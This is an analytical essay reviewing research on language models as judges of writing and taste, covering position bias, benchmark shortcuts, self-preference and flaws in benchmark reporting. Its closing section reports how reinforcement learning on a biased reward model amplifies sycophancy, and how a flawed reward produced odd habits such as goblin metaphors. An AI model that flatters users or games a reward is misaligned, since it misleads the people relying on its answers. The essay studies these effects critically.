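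Removing the author's name may not hide who wrote a text. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference is independent of the candidate's quality. Letters from Gemini models averaged 6.75 paragraphs, while those from GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 8.6, so an evaluator might favour a model's usual format without knowing which model wrote the letter. The developer can test for this with a baseline that always picks the same model's text.

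### The TasteBench pilot

*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) describes shortcuts in its own test, TasteBench. The test consists of 250 pairs of posters, photographs, logos, book covers, technical diagrams and similar items. Three experts chose the better-crafted item in each pair and were unanimous on 247. Wu and colleagues then ran simple rules that don't assess taste on the same pairs, and tested five models after shuffling the order of items within each pair.

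| | All | Visual | Brand | Book | Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 250 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Always pick the first item (original order) | 95.6% | 86.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick by a word in the filename | 91.2% | 85.0% | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pick at random | 55.2% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Five models (shuffled order) | 94.8–97.2% | 83.8–91.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

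The first rule picked whichever item came first. It scored 95.6% without looking at the content of either item, because the people who built the pairs usually put the one they meant to be better first. The second rule picked the item whose filename contained a telltale word such as "good". Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.6%, the same as the first rule.

After shuffling, the better item came first in only about 47% of the pairs, so the first rule no longer worked. Every model still scored 100% on three of the four domains. Wu and colleagues conclude that these pairs were too easy, which is probably right because the experts were unanimous on them too. But shuffling doesn't change the filenames, so a model that could read them would still have had a shortcut. Retesting the models with the files renamed would rule this out.

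Wu and colleagues also required at least 60% agreement among the experts. With three experts choosing between two items, at least two must agree, so this filter cannot remove any pairs. They later selected 107 harder pairs, on which the models still scored 100% in the same three domains. The models' scores on the visual pairs fell to between 67.5% and 82.5%, but a fall was almost guaranteed because Wu and colleagues chose those pairs partly for the models' mistakes. Only the 80 original visual pairs distinguish between models. The best model got 73 of them right and the worst 67, a difference that could easily be chance.

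Most of the items are visual, so the models' scores provide little evidence about how they judge text, but text datasets can contain the same construction errors. Someone who collects good essays from a magazine and bad ones from a chatbot may leave curly quotation marks in one group and straight ones in the other. A judge could then use the quotation marks to tell the groups apart, just as it could use a filename. Pairs of letters can also be too easy, for instance if every bad letter contains a smiling emoji. Wu and colleagues sensibly advise treating a domain where every model scores 100% as unmeasured, not solved.

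Hiding labels from a model judge, even carefully, can't remove any bias in how researchers chose the judge or weighted its criteria. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a single model judge to score AI-generated designs and award-winning ones, without showing it filenames, model names or award status. Only one image model, ArtArk, got a higher average than the award winners, and it has the same name as the account that hosts the benchmark's code.

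### Position bias

The position problem in TasteBench came from the data, but model judges also have position bias of their own, meaning they tend to choose an item because of where it appears. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, the share of pairs in which they picked the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Across eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, the error rate after a swap averaged 31.4%, and the steadiest judge's was 24.4%.

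Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, which a developer can measure by asking the same question twice in the same order. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of image editing, Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 10.5% of pairs when asked again and on 60.9% when the images swapped places, so position was the main cause. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links inconsistency to how close the two items are in quality, so a judge that often reverses its verdict may still rank items well when their quality clearly differs.

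The direction of position bias also varies between tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected its answers. When another study asked the same model to choose between baby names, it picked the first one 82% of the time. A developer therefore can't measure a model's position bias on one task and use that to correct for it on another. Scoring texts one at a time doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that the order of the score options in a rubric also affects the judge.

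The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders. The developer can average the two results, as Baig and colleagues did in TASTE, or keep only the verdicts that stay the same. The second method drops the pairs that were hard for the judge, so it overstates the judge's accuracy unless the developer counts the dropped pairs as errors.

### What a score means when both orders must be right

Pan, Liu and colleagues (September 2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, count them as errors. Their test measures taste in long technical projects, meaning the ability to choose the better direction before the results are known. Its 502 questions come from records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research. Some questions compare two attempts at the same task, one that succeeded and one that took a different direction and failed. In others, an agent tried one approach, failed, and recovered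 with another. The model reads the record up to the decision and chooses between the two directions.

One question concerns a language model with a damaged table of word representations. An agent could retrain the table while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, or multiply the whole table by different numbers. The correct answer is to retrain, because in the recorded attempts retraining reduced the model's error score to 7.38, while the best multiplication reached only 10.15.

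A model gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both orders. A model that guesses independently each time is right in both with probability

½ × ½ = ¼

so it scores 25%. A model that always picks the first option is right in exactly one of the two orders, and scores 0%. Pan and colleagues tested 14 models. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 59.5%.

However, 25% is too low a baseline for a model that usually picks the same option in both orders. A rule such as "pick the longer option" always does this, so it scores 50% even if length is unrelated to which option is better. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much more like such a rule than like a guesser, with 54 split results (right in one order and wrong in the other) and 156 double errors. Independent guesses would produce twice as many split results as double errors.

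A fairer comparison uses only the questions where a model chose the same option both times, because a consistent model with no taste would get half of them right.

| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 292 | 156 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 254 | 197 | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 204 | 184 | 53% |

On the questions where DeepSeek V4 Flash made a stable choice, it was right barely more than half the time, and with 388 questions the difference from a coin toss could be luck. Its official score of 43.3% still looks far better than the 25% expected from guessing.

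Pan and colleagues also checked whether the wording of the options revealed the answers. They showed the two options, without the task or the record, to four judge models that were not among the 14. On the proposed software questions that compared two attempts, these models still picked the right option 76% to 86% of the time. Pan and colleagues then discarded every question that all four got right, which removed 1,080 of the 1,809 questions proposed across the whole test. On the software questions in the final test, the four models scored between 35% and 64%.

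Some of that fall was inevitable, because the filter removed only questions that the judges had answered correctly. Another model might also use clues that all four missed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked first, also wrote the questions. It didn't set the answers, which come from recorded outcomes, but it may be better at guessing them from its own phrasing. Running all 14 models on the wording alone would show how much this matters.

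The models' average score fell from 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record to 21.0% when only further work could reveal the answer. Pan and colleagues interpret this as limited foresight. But each answer depends on how particular attempts turned out, and a good decision can have a bad result, so perhaps nobody could do well on the questions that required further work. Two human reviewers chose a direction before seeing the outcomes, and the accuracy of those choices would have provided a benchmark. Pan and colleagues report agreement only for the verdicts the reviewers gave after seeing the outcomes, which matched the answer key 98.8% of the time when the reviewers had a clear preference.

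### Consistent preferences that have nothing to do with quality

Models have stable preferences that can let them pass a two-order test without having any taste. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of baby names, invented city names and numbers, with each pair shown in both orders and 50 wordings of the question.

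All five models preferred larger numbers, choosing them 70% to 79% of the time. They chose names that began with a vowel over other names in 60% to 76% of comparisons. They also preferred names that were popular among babies born in 2020, which may be reasonable when advising new parents, but there is no comparable reason to prefer larger numbers.

The title refers to "bouba" and "kiki", made-up words that people tend to match with round and spiky shapes respectively. Blumer and colleagues report that models prefer names with softer, bouba-like sounds, but their own baseline makes this finding look weak. They put all the names in a random order and let that order decide every comparison. In one such order, the softer name won 58% of the time, while the models chose it between 53% and 62% of the time. All five models leaned the same way, which supports the finding somewhat, but the preference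 for larger numbers is far better established.

The wording of the question changed the preferences. When asked which item it would "put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the item that came first alphabetically or, for numbers, the larger one. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but other shifts had no obvious explanation. A developer should ask a taste question in several ways and check that the better items don't share an irrelevant feature the judge favors. This matters most for close pairs, where a small preference for certain sounds could decide the result.

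### Learning taste from citations

A model comparing scientific papers can take an obvious shortcut by picking the one by the more famous author. Citation counts provide a ready-made answer key for these comparisons. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (March 2026), Tong, Li and colleagues used citations to train models that judge research.

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and roughly the same date, in which one paper had clearly more citations. They gave a model the two titles, abstracts and dates, had it reason about them, and rewarded it for choosing the more cited paper. The table shows the results for their best judge, built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. An answer counted as correct only if the judge chose the more cited paper whichever of the two was shown first.

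| What decides the better paper | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the same period as the training data | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer reviewers' scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so the trained judge's lead is too small to mean much. Memory of famous papers can't explain the results, because the judge scored 81.4% on 194 pairs published after the underlying model's release.

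Tong and colleagues ran two further tests on the best judge and a smaller one to control for fame and fashion. The first used 541 pairs of papers from the same subfield and the same quarter of a year, with the same computer scientist linked to both papers. The second used 245 pairs from the same subfield and year with similar titles and abstracts. Training improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, compared with 13.0 points for the best judge and 19.2 for the smaller one on the main test.

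So the judges had learned more than how to recognise well-known people, institutions or broad topics. The smaller gains suggest that these cues did help on the main test, although the sets of pairs may also differ in difficulty. Neither test controls for every cue. When two papers share an author, one may still have a famous co-author that the other lacks, and the pairs with similar topics don't share an author.

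A gain in two-order accuracy can also overstate what a model has learned about quality. The smallest model in the study rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. Independent guessing would give 25%, so the model must have started by favouring one position or failing to answer properly. Fixing that alone could have raised its score to 50% without any ability to judge quality, so its accuracy after training is better evidence than the size of the gain.

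The main objection is that citations measure attention. Researchers cite papers they have noticed, papers that provide a handy tool, and papers from widely followed laboratories. In one of the study's own examples, the judge correctly preferred a paper on an optimisation method to one on generating training data, on the grounds that the method would stay useful for longer. But the optimisation paper came from the team behind the Qwen models, so a rule that picked the better-known laboratory would also have been right.

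The best evidence against this objection is the peer review result, because reviewers score a paper's merits and the judge never trained on their scores. But the test was easy, because Tong and colleagues took papers from the top and bottom tenth of each year's ratings, and the typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The result for online attention doesn't answer the objection, because it comes from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in places such as social media and the news. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this measures attention and not scientific quality, so success on it supports the critics, if anything.

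Tong and colleagues accept that their controls can't remove every bias and that some important papers attract few citations at first. They also appeal to Hume's idea of a joint verdict, but Hume wanted judges with practice and no prejudice, whereas anyone who publishes a paper can cite another. Their judge model has learned something about which research other scientists take up, and part of that overlaps with what reviewers value. A direct test of taste would use papers whose quality doesn't match the attention they get, for example by pairing little-cited papers that specialists rate highly with popular ones they consider weak.

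### Taste and pattern matching

Leibo and colleagues theorise that people choose fitting behaviour by completing patterns they learned from their culture. If an editor's taste works the same way, a sceptic who dismisses a model that passes all these tests because it only matches patterns would have to dismiss editors too. It is then more useful to test how far a pattern carries over to new genres, other periods and deliberately altered texts.

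An editor who has learned not to bury the main news will apply that lesson to a condolence letter, a refusal or a complaint from 1990. A rule that counts uses of the phrase "during this difficult time" works only while bad letters contain it. Once models learn to avoid the phrase, the rule can no longer detect bad letters, but the editor can still tell a good letter from a dull one.

Some of the studies partially test this. When Tong and colleagues trained their best judge only on computer science, it gained 9.3 points in that field, 6.5 in physics and 3.4 in mathematics. Pan and colleagues trained a model on half of their software questions. Its accuracy in a single order rose from 48.6% to 92.9% on the tasks it had trained on, while its average accuracy over both orders rose from 42.7% to 62.4% on tasks it had never seen. Much of the improvement was therefore memorisation, but a substantial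 part carried over to new tasks. Both halves came from the same eleven software projects, so the test doesn't show whether the judgement would work on an unfamiliar project.

Edited texts provide a stricter test. *What is Good?* (2026) takes good writing, weakens its vocabulary, craft or voice, and checks whether a model's quality score falls. A developer should also make changes that don't affect quality, such as replacing one plain word with another, and check that the score stays the same.

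The phone company could combine these ideas. It would first collect editors' verdicts on this year's condolence letters, then fit a surface baseline and a model judge to them. Without any further adjustment, it would try both on refusals and apologies, on letters from the 1990s, and on specially edited pairs. In each edited pair, one letter would keep a stock phrase but put the news that no more bills will come in the first line. The other would have no stock phrases but leave the news until the end. Editors who hadn't helped with the original verdicts would judge everything too. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

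| | This year's letters | Refusals and apologies | 1990s letters | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | 75% | 56% | 52% | 15% |
| Judge that relies on surface cues | 78% | 58% | 55% | 22% |
| Judge with taste that carries over | 78% | 72% | 68% | 74% |
| New editors | 83% | 77% | 72% | 80% |

The two judges are equally accurate on this year's letters but differ everywhere else. The edited pairs are still essential because some shortcuts also work in other genres and periods. If longer letters happen to be better in every genre and period, a judge that prefers longer letters will do well on all of them.

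The new editors are needed because human taste doesn't carry over perfectly either. Someone who judges business letters very well may be unable to judge sonnets, which Hume would put down to lack of practice. Failure in a distant genre therefore counts against a judge only if people with similar experience do better. Standards also change over time. An editor today may find a 1990s letter stiff when its first readers thought it properly respectful, so the company has to decide whose standard the answer key should follow.

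No set of tests can rule out every shortcut, because there may be a cue nobody has tried. Some people will also say taste requires feeling something about the work, which a record of choices can't show. But a company that wants help choosing between drafts needs a judge that chooses well between letters it hasn't seen, and the company can test for that.

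## Using models to judge writing

The phone company sends far more letters than its editors can read, so it wants a model judge to choose between drafts. Before relying on one, it should take five steps.

1. Set aside human labels that the judge has never seen. The editors might choose the better letter in 300 pairs, which the company then keeps out of the judge's training and instructions. If staff try ten sets of instructions and keep the one that scores best on those pairs, part of its score will be luck, so they need other pairs for the final test.
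2. Show the judge every pair in both orders, since many judges favour whichever letter comes first or second.
3. Report results for each kind of letter. A judge that is right 75% of the time overall may be right on 80% of billing letters and 50% of condolences. With only 100 pairs of a kind, the margin of error is about ten points either way.
4. Find out how well a person does at the same task. The company can hold back one editor at a time, then compare both that editor and the judge with the majority of the others.
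5. Have the judge compare its own letters with other models' letters, and check that it doesn't prefer its own more often than the editors do.

A developer's opinion of a judge can depend on whose labels they use. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* compares two judges' scores for summaries with those of experts and crowd workers. On coherence, consistency and relevance, both judges agreed with the experts far more than with the crowd, and more than the crowd agreed with the experts. A developer who had only the crowd's labels would have greatly underrated both judges. On fluency, though, the judges and the crowd all agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance.

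A model judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being more accurate than a good expert. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports. A model judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. If the experts chose independently, the calculation used for the raters in TASTE, the test of research proposals, implies that each picked the more popular report in a pair about 70% of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular report would therefore match an individual expert about 70% of the time. The 68% suggests that the judge picked the reports most experts preferred, but not that it was more accurate than a good expert. Even that is uncertain with only ten pairs, since the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

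### LitBench

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, March 2026) tested judges on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for stories, others write them, and readers upvote the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They used 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

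Fein and colleagues used several rules to make the labels more reliable. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, and the loser could have at most three quarters of the winner's. The winner also had to have been posted later, because older stories have had more time to collect votes. The winner was longer in 65% of the pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter winners balanced. These rules seem to have helped. A small reward model trained without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy, and one trained without the length balancing levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories, even though both had many times more training pairs.

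| Judge | Accuracy on the test pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no training on stories | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, no training on stories | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no training on stories | 73% |
| Trained reward model | 78% |
| Language model trained to name the better story | 78% |
| Language model trained to give reasons first | 72% |

The trained judges had only 7 to 12 billion parameters but beat the best untrained judge by five points, a gap too large to be luck on 2,480 pairs. Training the judge to give reasons made it worse. Fein and colleagues think reasoning adds noise to judgments of literary quality. Poor reasons could also explain the result, since GPT-4.1 wrote them and was right only 70% of the time when it acted as a judge itself.

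Fein and colleagues then tested the trained reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 paid readers compared the two. Readers chose the story it ranked higher 56.4% of the time. This is weak support for Fein and colleagues' conclusion that the reward model works on AI-written stories, because the pairs came from opposite ends of its ranking, where its choices should have been easiest to confirm. With one pair per prompt and 10 to 13 readers per pair, the margin of error would be at least 4.5 percentage points. Stories by the same model for the same prompt may also be so alike that readers have little preference between them, but this can't be checked because the study doesn't report how often readers agreed with each other.

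The same reward model did badly on most other tests of writing. Fein and colleagues ran it on five sets of pairs that were largely written by language models or consisted of edited drafts. It scored 67% on one set and between 47% and 54% on the other four. Yet researchers use judges of this kind on AI text. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) scores stories by language models with a judge trained to predict Reddit upvotes. A higher score is some evidence that a model's stories have moved towards what Reddit readers like in each other's stories, but much weaker evidence that they are better.

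### What upvotes measure

An upvote shows that a reader of one forum liked a story enough to click. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes also depend on humour, social dynamics, the time of posting and the author's reputation. Their rule about posting times removes the advantage of posting early but not that of being well known. It may even favour known authors, since a writer with followers can post late and still get more upvotes. Small differences in votes are also unreliable. A story with 14 upvotes can count as better than one with 10, although a gap of four is smaller than the random variation expected in counts of that size (√24, or about 4.9).

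Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs. Winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing, and grammatical errors rarely separated them. The researchers also trained a simple predictor on 32 features that software had extracted from the texts, and it was right 61% of the time. Characters' inner thoughts and comments on the story's own telling counted in a story's favour. Sustained first-person narration counted most heavily against a story, but it looks more like a habit of this forum than a fault in writing.

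Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to find out how much of the forum's preference people could put into words. They had language models propose criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud", score each story on them, and predict its popularity from the scores. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while eight criteria gave 0.61 and 144 gave 0.665. They estimated that adding more criteria would never raise it above 0.67.

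A model trained on the stories and their votes reached 0.79. Some of that came from cues unrelated to quality, and as Spangher and colleagues removed more of them, the figure fell towards 0.73. So about a fifth of the model's gain over guessing (0.06 of 0.29) was spurious. Its remaining lead over the written criteria is small, but when the two picked different stories, readers had favoured the trained model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's.

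Spangher and colleagues say that none of the explanations they tested other than unspoken taste accounts for this lead, but they don't claim that taste is the cause. Two people read texts, from this and other fields, that the trained model rated highly and the criteria underrated. They mostly noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define well enough for a judge to score.

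### WritingPreferenceBench

Upvotes reflect many influences besides taste, so Ying, Li and colleagues tried to isolate taste by having experts compare texts with no obvious errors. Their paper, *Beyond Correctness* (first posted October 2025, revised January 2026), presents WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and scripts to product manuals and eulogies. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was included if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths did not differ greatly.

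According to the abstract, standard reward models were right 52.7% of the time and model judges 53.9%, while reward models that reason before choosing reached 81.8%. The tables of the revised version give a more complicated picture:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Best standard reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Three reasoning reward models, average | 67.0% | 62.1% |
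| Best reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Fourteen model judges, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Best model judge | 68.7% | 62.7% |

The 81.8% is the score of one reasoning reward model in one language. The other two reasoning models scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the best standard reward model. The top model's 85.9% on English scripts is also impossible, because every other reward model's score on those scripts fits a set of 23 pairs, and no number of correct answers out of 23 gives 85.9%.

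RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, almost nine standard errors above 50%, so Ying and colleagues are wrong to include it when they describe the standard reward models as statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The English average also probably includes a copying error, because the rows for two different reward models, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, are identical except for one entry (48.0 against 49.0). At least one of the rows must be wrong, and leaving one out raises the English average to 54.2%. The paper's claim that larger standard models do no better depends partly on the same row.

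The results by genre are even less secure. All but one of the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of 1/11, so the 18.2% that the abstract gives as evidence of instability is 2 pairs out of 11. According to the paper, each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but 51 categories would then need 1,020 Chinese pairs and there are 600. The number of pairs in a genre also seems to differ between the two main tables, since the scores for Chinese non-fiction fit 47 pairs for the reward models and 59 for the judges. Thirteen of the fourteen judges scored below 50% on the 23 pairs of English scripts. That is too consistent to be luck in individual models, so those pairs probably share some feature that misleads the judges.

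Length is the most serious problem. The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, with standard deviations of 1,802 and 593. In Chinese the averages are 1,874 and 1,458. Ying and colleagues see the wider spread among preferred texts as a mark of creativity, which they say takes many forms while mediocre writing follows a formula. They may be right, but a judge could still score above 50% by picking the longer text, and the paper reports no such baseline. It also doesn't report results with the order of the texts swapped, or how often the annotators agreed.

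*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer judge set-ups on 263 of the pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, partly because its verdicts conflicted on 46% of the pairs when the texts were swapped. A rubric raised its score to 57.2% but made almost no difference on average.

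Some of the original conclusions therefore still hold. Most untrained judges and standard reward models do poorly on these pairs, and the better ones get about two thirds right. The three reasoning reward models did better on average, but most of that advantage comes from one model, and in LitBench training a judge to reason lowered its accuracy. The evidence is too weak to say that accuracy depends on reasoning, that size doesn't help, or that any particular judge is bad at poetry. The test also doesn't isolate taste, because length could explain some of the right answers.

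### Why accuracies from different tests can't be compared

It is tempting to put the two results together and conclude that judges manage 73% on ordinary stories but only 54% once someone has removed the errors. The figures don't support this, because each test keeps only pairs that are clear enough by its own rule. Suppose a judge's chance of being right depends on the gap in quality d, measured in points on an editor's scale:

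P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8d))

One judge is right on 60% of pairs half a point apart, 69% of pairs one point apart and 83% of pairs two points apart. It scores 71% on a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of pair. A second judge is less sensitive (0.6, compared with 0.8 for the first), but it scores 77% and looks better if its developers test it only on pairs two points apart.

LitBench requires one text in each pair to have at least a quarter fewer upvotes than the other. WritingPreferenceBench requires a one-point gap in annotators' scores, and TASTE requires a two-point gap and a confident rater. The 66% limit on predicting HUMAINE's votes comes from contests that were not selected for having a clear winner. There is no way to convert a gap in upvotes into points on a four-level scale. The tests also differ in how often their labels are wrong, and wrong labels lower the score that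 even a perfect judge could get.

A developer comparing two judges has to run both on the same pairs of texts. Developers can compare two tests by running one judge on both and reporting how often people agree on each. Accuracy broken down by the gap in quality between the two texts is more informative than a single figure, because it shows whether a judge fails only on close calls, where people hesitate too, or also on pairs that any editor would find easy.

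### Whether judges favour their own writing

A model that ranks its own letters first may simply write the best ones. Testing for self-preference therefore requires comparing its judgments with those of human editors, and preferably with those of a second model. Suppose the editors prefer model A's letters to model B's in 55% of pairs, model A prefers its own in 72%, and an unrelated model C prefers A's in 60%. Model A chooses its own letters 17 percentage points more often than the editors do. Model C also chooses them 5 points more often than the editors, so 5 of the 17 points may reflect a taste that models share. The other 12 are better evidence of self-preference.

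In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) report a preference for AI text in general, which they call self-preference. They collected 100 stories by people from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five language models. Llama 3.3 70B and 115 volunteers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without being told who wrote them. Llama wrote none of the stories, so it couldn't have favoured its own. For self-preference in the strict sense, Tutone and colleagues cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that models recognise and favour their own text.

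| | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The readers' ratings showed a significant difference on only two of the eleven qualities, while Llama's showed one on all eleven. On novelty, Llama's gap was more than four times the readers', but on overall creativity the two gaps were almost the same size. Llama's creativity gap was significant only because Llama gave nearly every story the top mark, including all 100 AI stories. A developer can't use a judge like this to find out which of two AI stories is more creative, and this is a worse fault here than the bias.

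The readers' scores are also an unreliable standard, because each story had only about two ratings. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and some may have read the human stories in an AI translation. That could have hidden differences between human and AI prose that they would have noticed in the original.

Self-preference might also have affected WritingPreferenceBench. The three best judges in English were Doubao-1.5-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, and Ying and colleagues list the first two and "Claude 4" among the models that wrote the benchmark's texts. If the annotators often preferred these models' texts, judges that favoured their own work would have scored higher on accuracy. This is only a suspicion, because the paper names just four of the twenty models that wrote texts and doesn't report results separately for each. LitBench mostly avoids the problem because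 its test stories come from people on a forum, although some of those people may have used a chatbot after 2022.

### Where people and models differ about creativity

In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, people's scores for creativity correlated most strongly with their scores for qualities including novelty, originality and surprise. Llama's scores for creativity correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration (richness of detail) and did not correlate with its scores for surprise. Chen and colleagues describe a similar mistake by a newer judge, Qwen3-Max. It gave 9.26 to a research report of about 12,000 tokens that addressed the user's question in only a few sentences, while people gave the report 5.87.

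For *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (July 2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues asked six models, mostly small ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how important 26 standards are to creativity. Earlier research had found that people use all 26. On average, the models counted only 17 as important. They put novelty first and largely dismissed the social setting of an idea, such as whether it is fashionable or comes from a well-known brand.

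The researchers then had the models and three trained evaluators score 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. The models' average score correlated with the evaluators' average at 0.50, and individual models' scores at 0.41 to 0.52. A single evaluator's reliability was 0.45. By the formula used for the empathy experts in the study by Kumar and colleagues, this means a fourth evaluator would have correlated with the average of the other three at about 0.57. The best model therefore agreed with the evaluators nearly as well as another trained person would have. Lyu and colleagues also found that models which had named more standards agreed better with people, but with only six models, this could easily reflect some other difference between them.

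In a final experiment, 1,195 people and the six models rated the creativity of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about the product's reputation or market. The sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. People's ratings of fashionable products rose by 0.33 points.

Whether this is a flaw in the models depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a product to sell may want to know what buyers will think, which depends partly on fashion. But Hume would have called it prejudice to think an idea more creative because a famous brand is behind it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that models might be useful for screening research proposals because they discount the proposer's status. A model judge can disagree with people because it lacks one of their biases, and a developer who tunes it to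 agree with them more may introduce that bias.

Newer models agree with experts more closely, at least about research ideas. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves and 0.43 for a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the experts' average, a fourth expert's scores would have correlated somewhat more strongly, at about 0.67. Agreement was lowest on soundness, both among the experts and between the experts and the models. Soundness was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

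## What happens when models are trained on these scores

A judge that slightly overrates flattering letters does limited harm if the phone company only uses it to choose between two drafts, but it can do much more if the company trains a model on its scores. Training repeats the mistake over thousands of drafts, and the model learns to write more flattering letters.

### How a small flaw grows

Suppose the company's raters usually choose the better letter but lean a little towards flattering ones, as HUMAINE's voters did. A reward model trained on their choices learns to give flattering letters a bonus, say 0.5 on its scale. The company then trains its language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes letters, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring letters more likely.

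Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to the model. In the idealised version of the usual method, which keeps the model from straying too far from its starting point, the new probability of a letter is proportional to

original probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes. If flattering letters are otherwise as good as the rest, the odds of getting one are multiplied by e^(0.5β). A model that used to flatter 20% of customers will flatter 29% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 4, although the raters' bias is the same in both cases.

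Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have this flaw, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average, and less on the others. A developer who looked only at the reward models' average behaviour would therefore miss the questions on which training increases sycophancy. The agreeing replies came from a model instructed to agree, so the 30–40% figure could differ for replies written without that instruction.

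Training on a flawed score can produce habits much odder than flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, with a reward meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common in Nerdy answers as in others.

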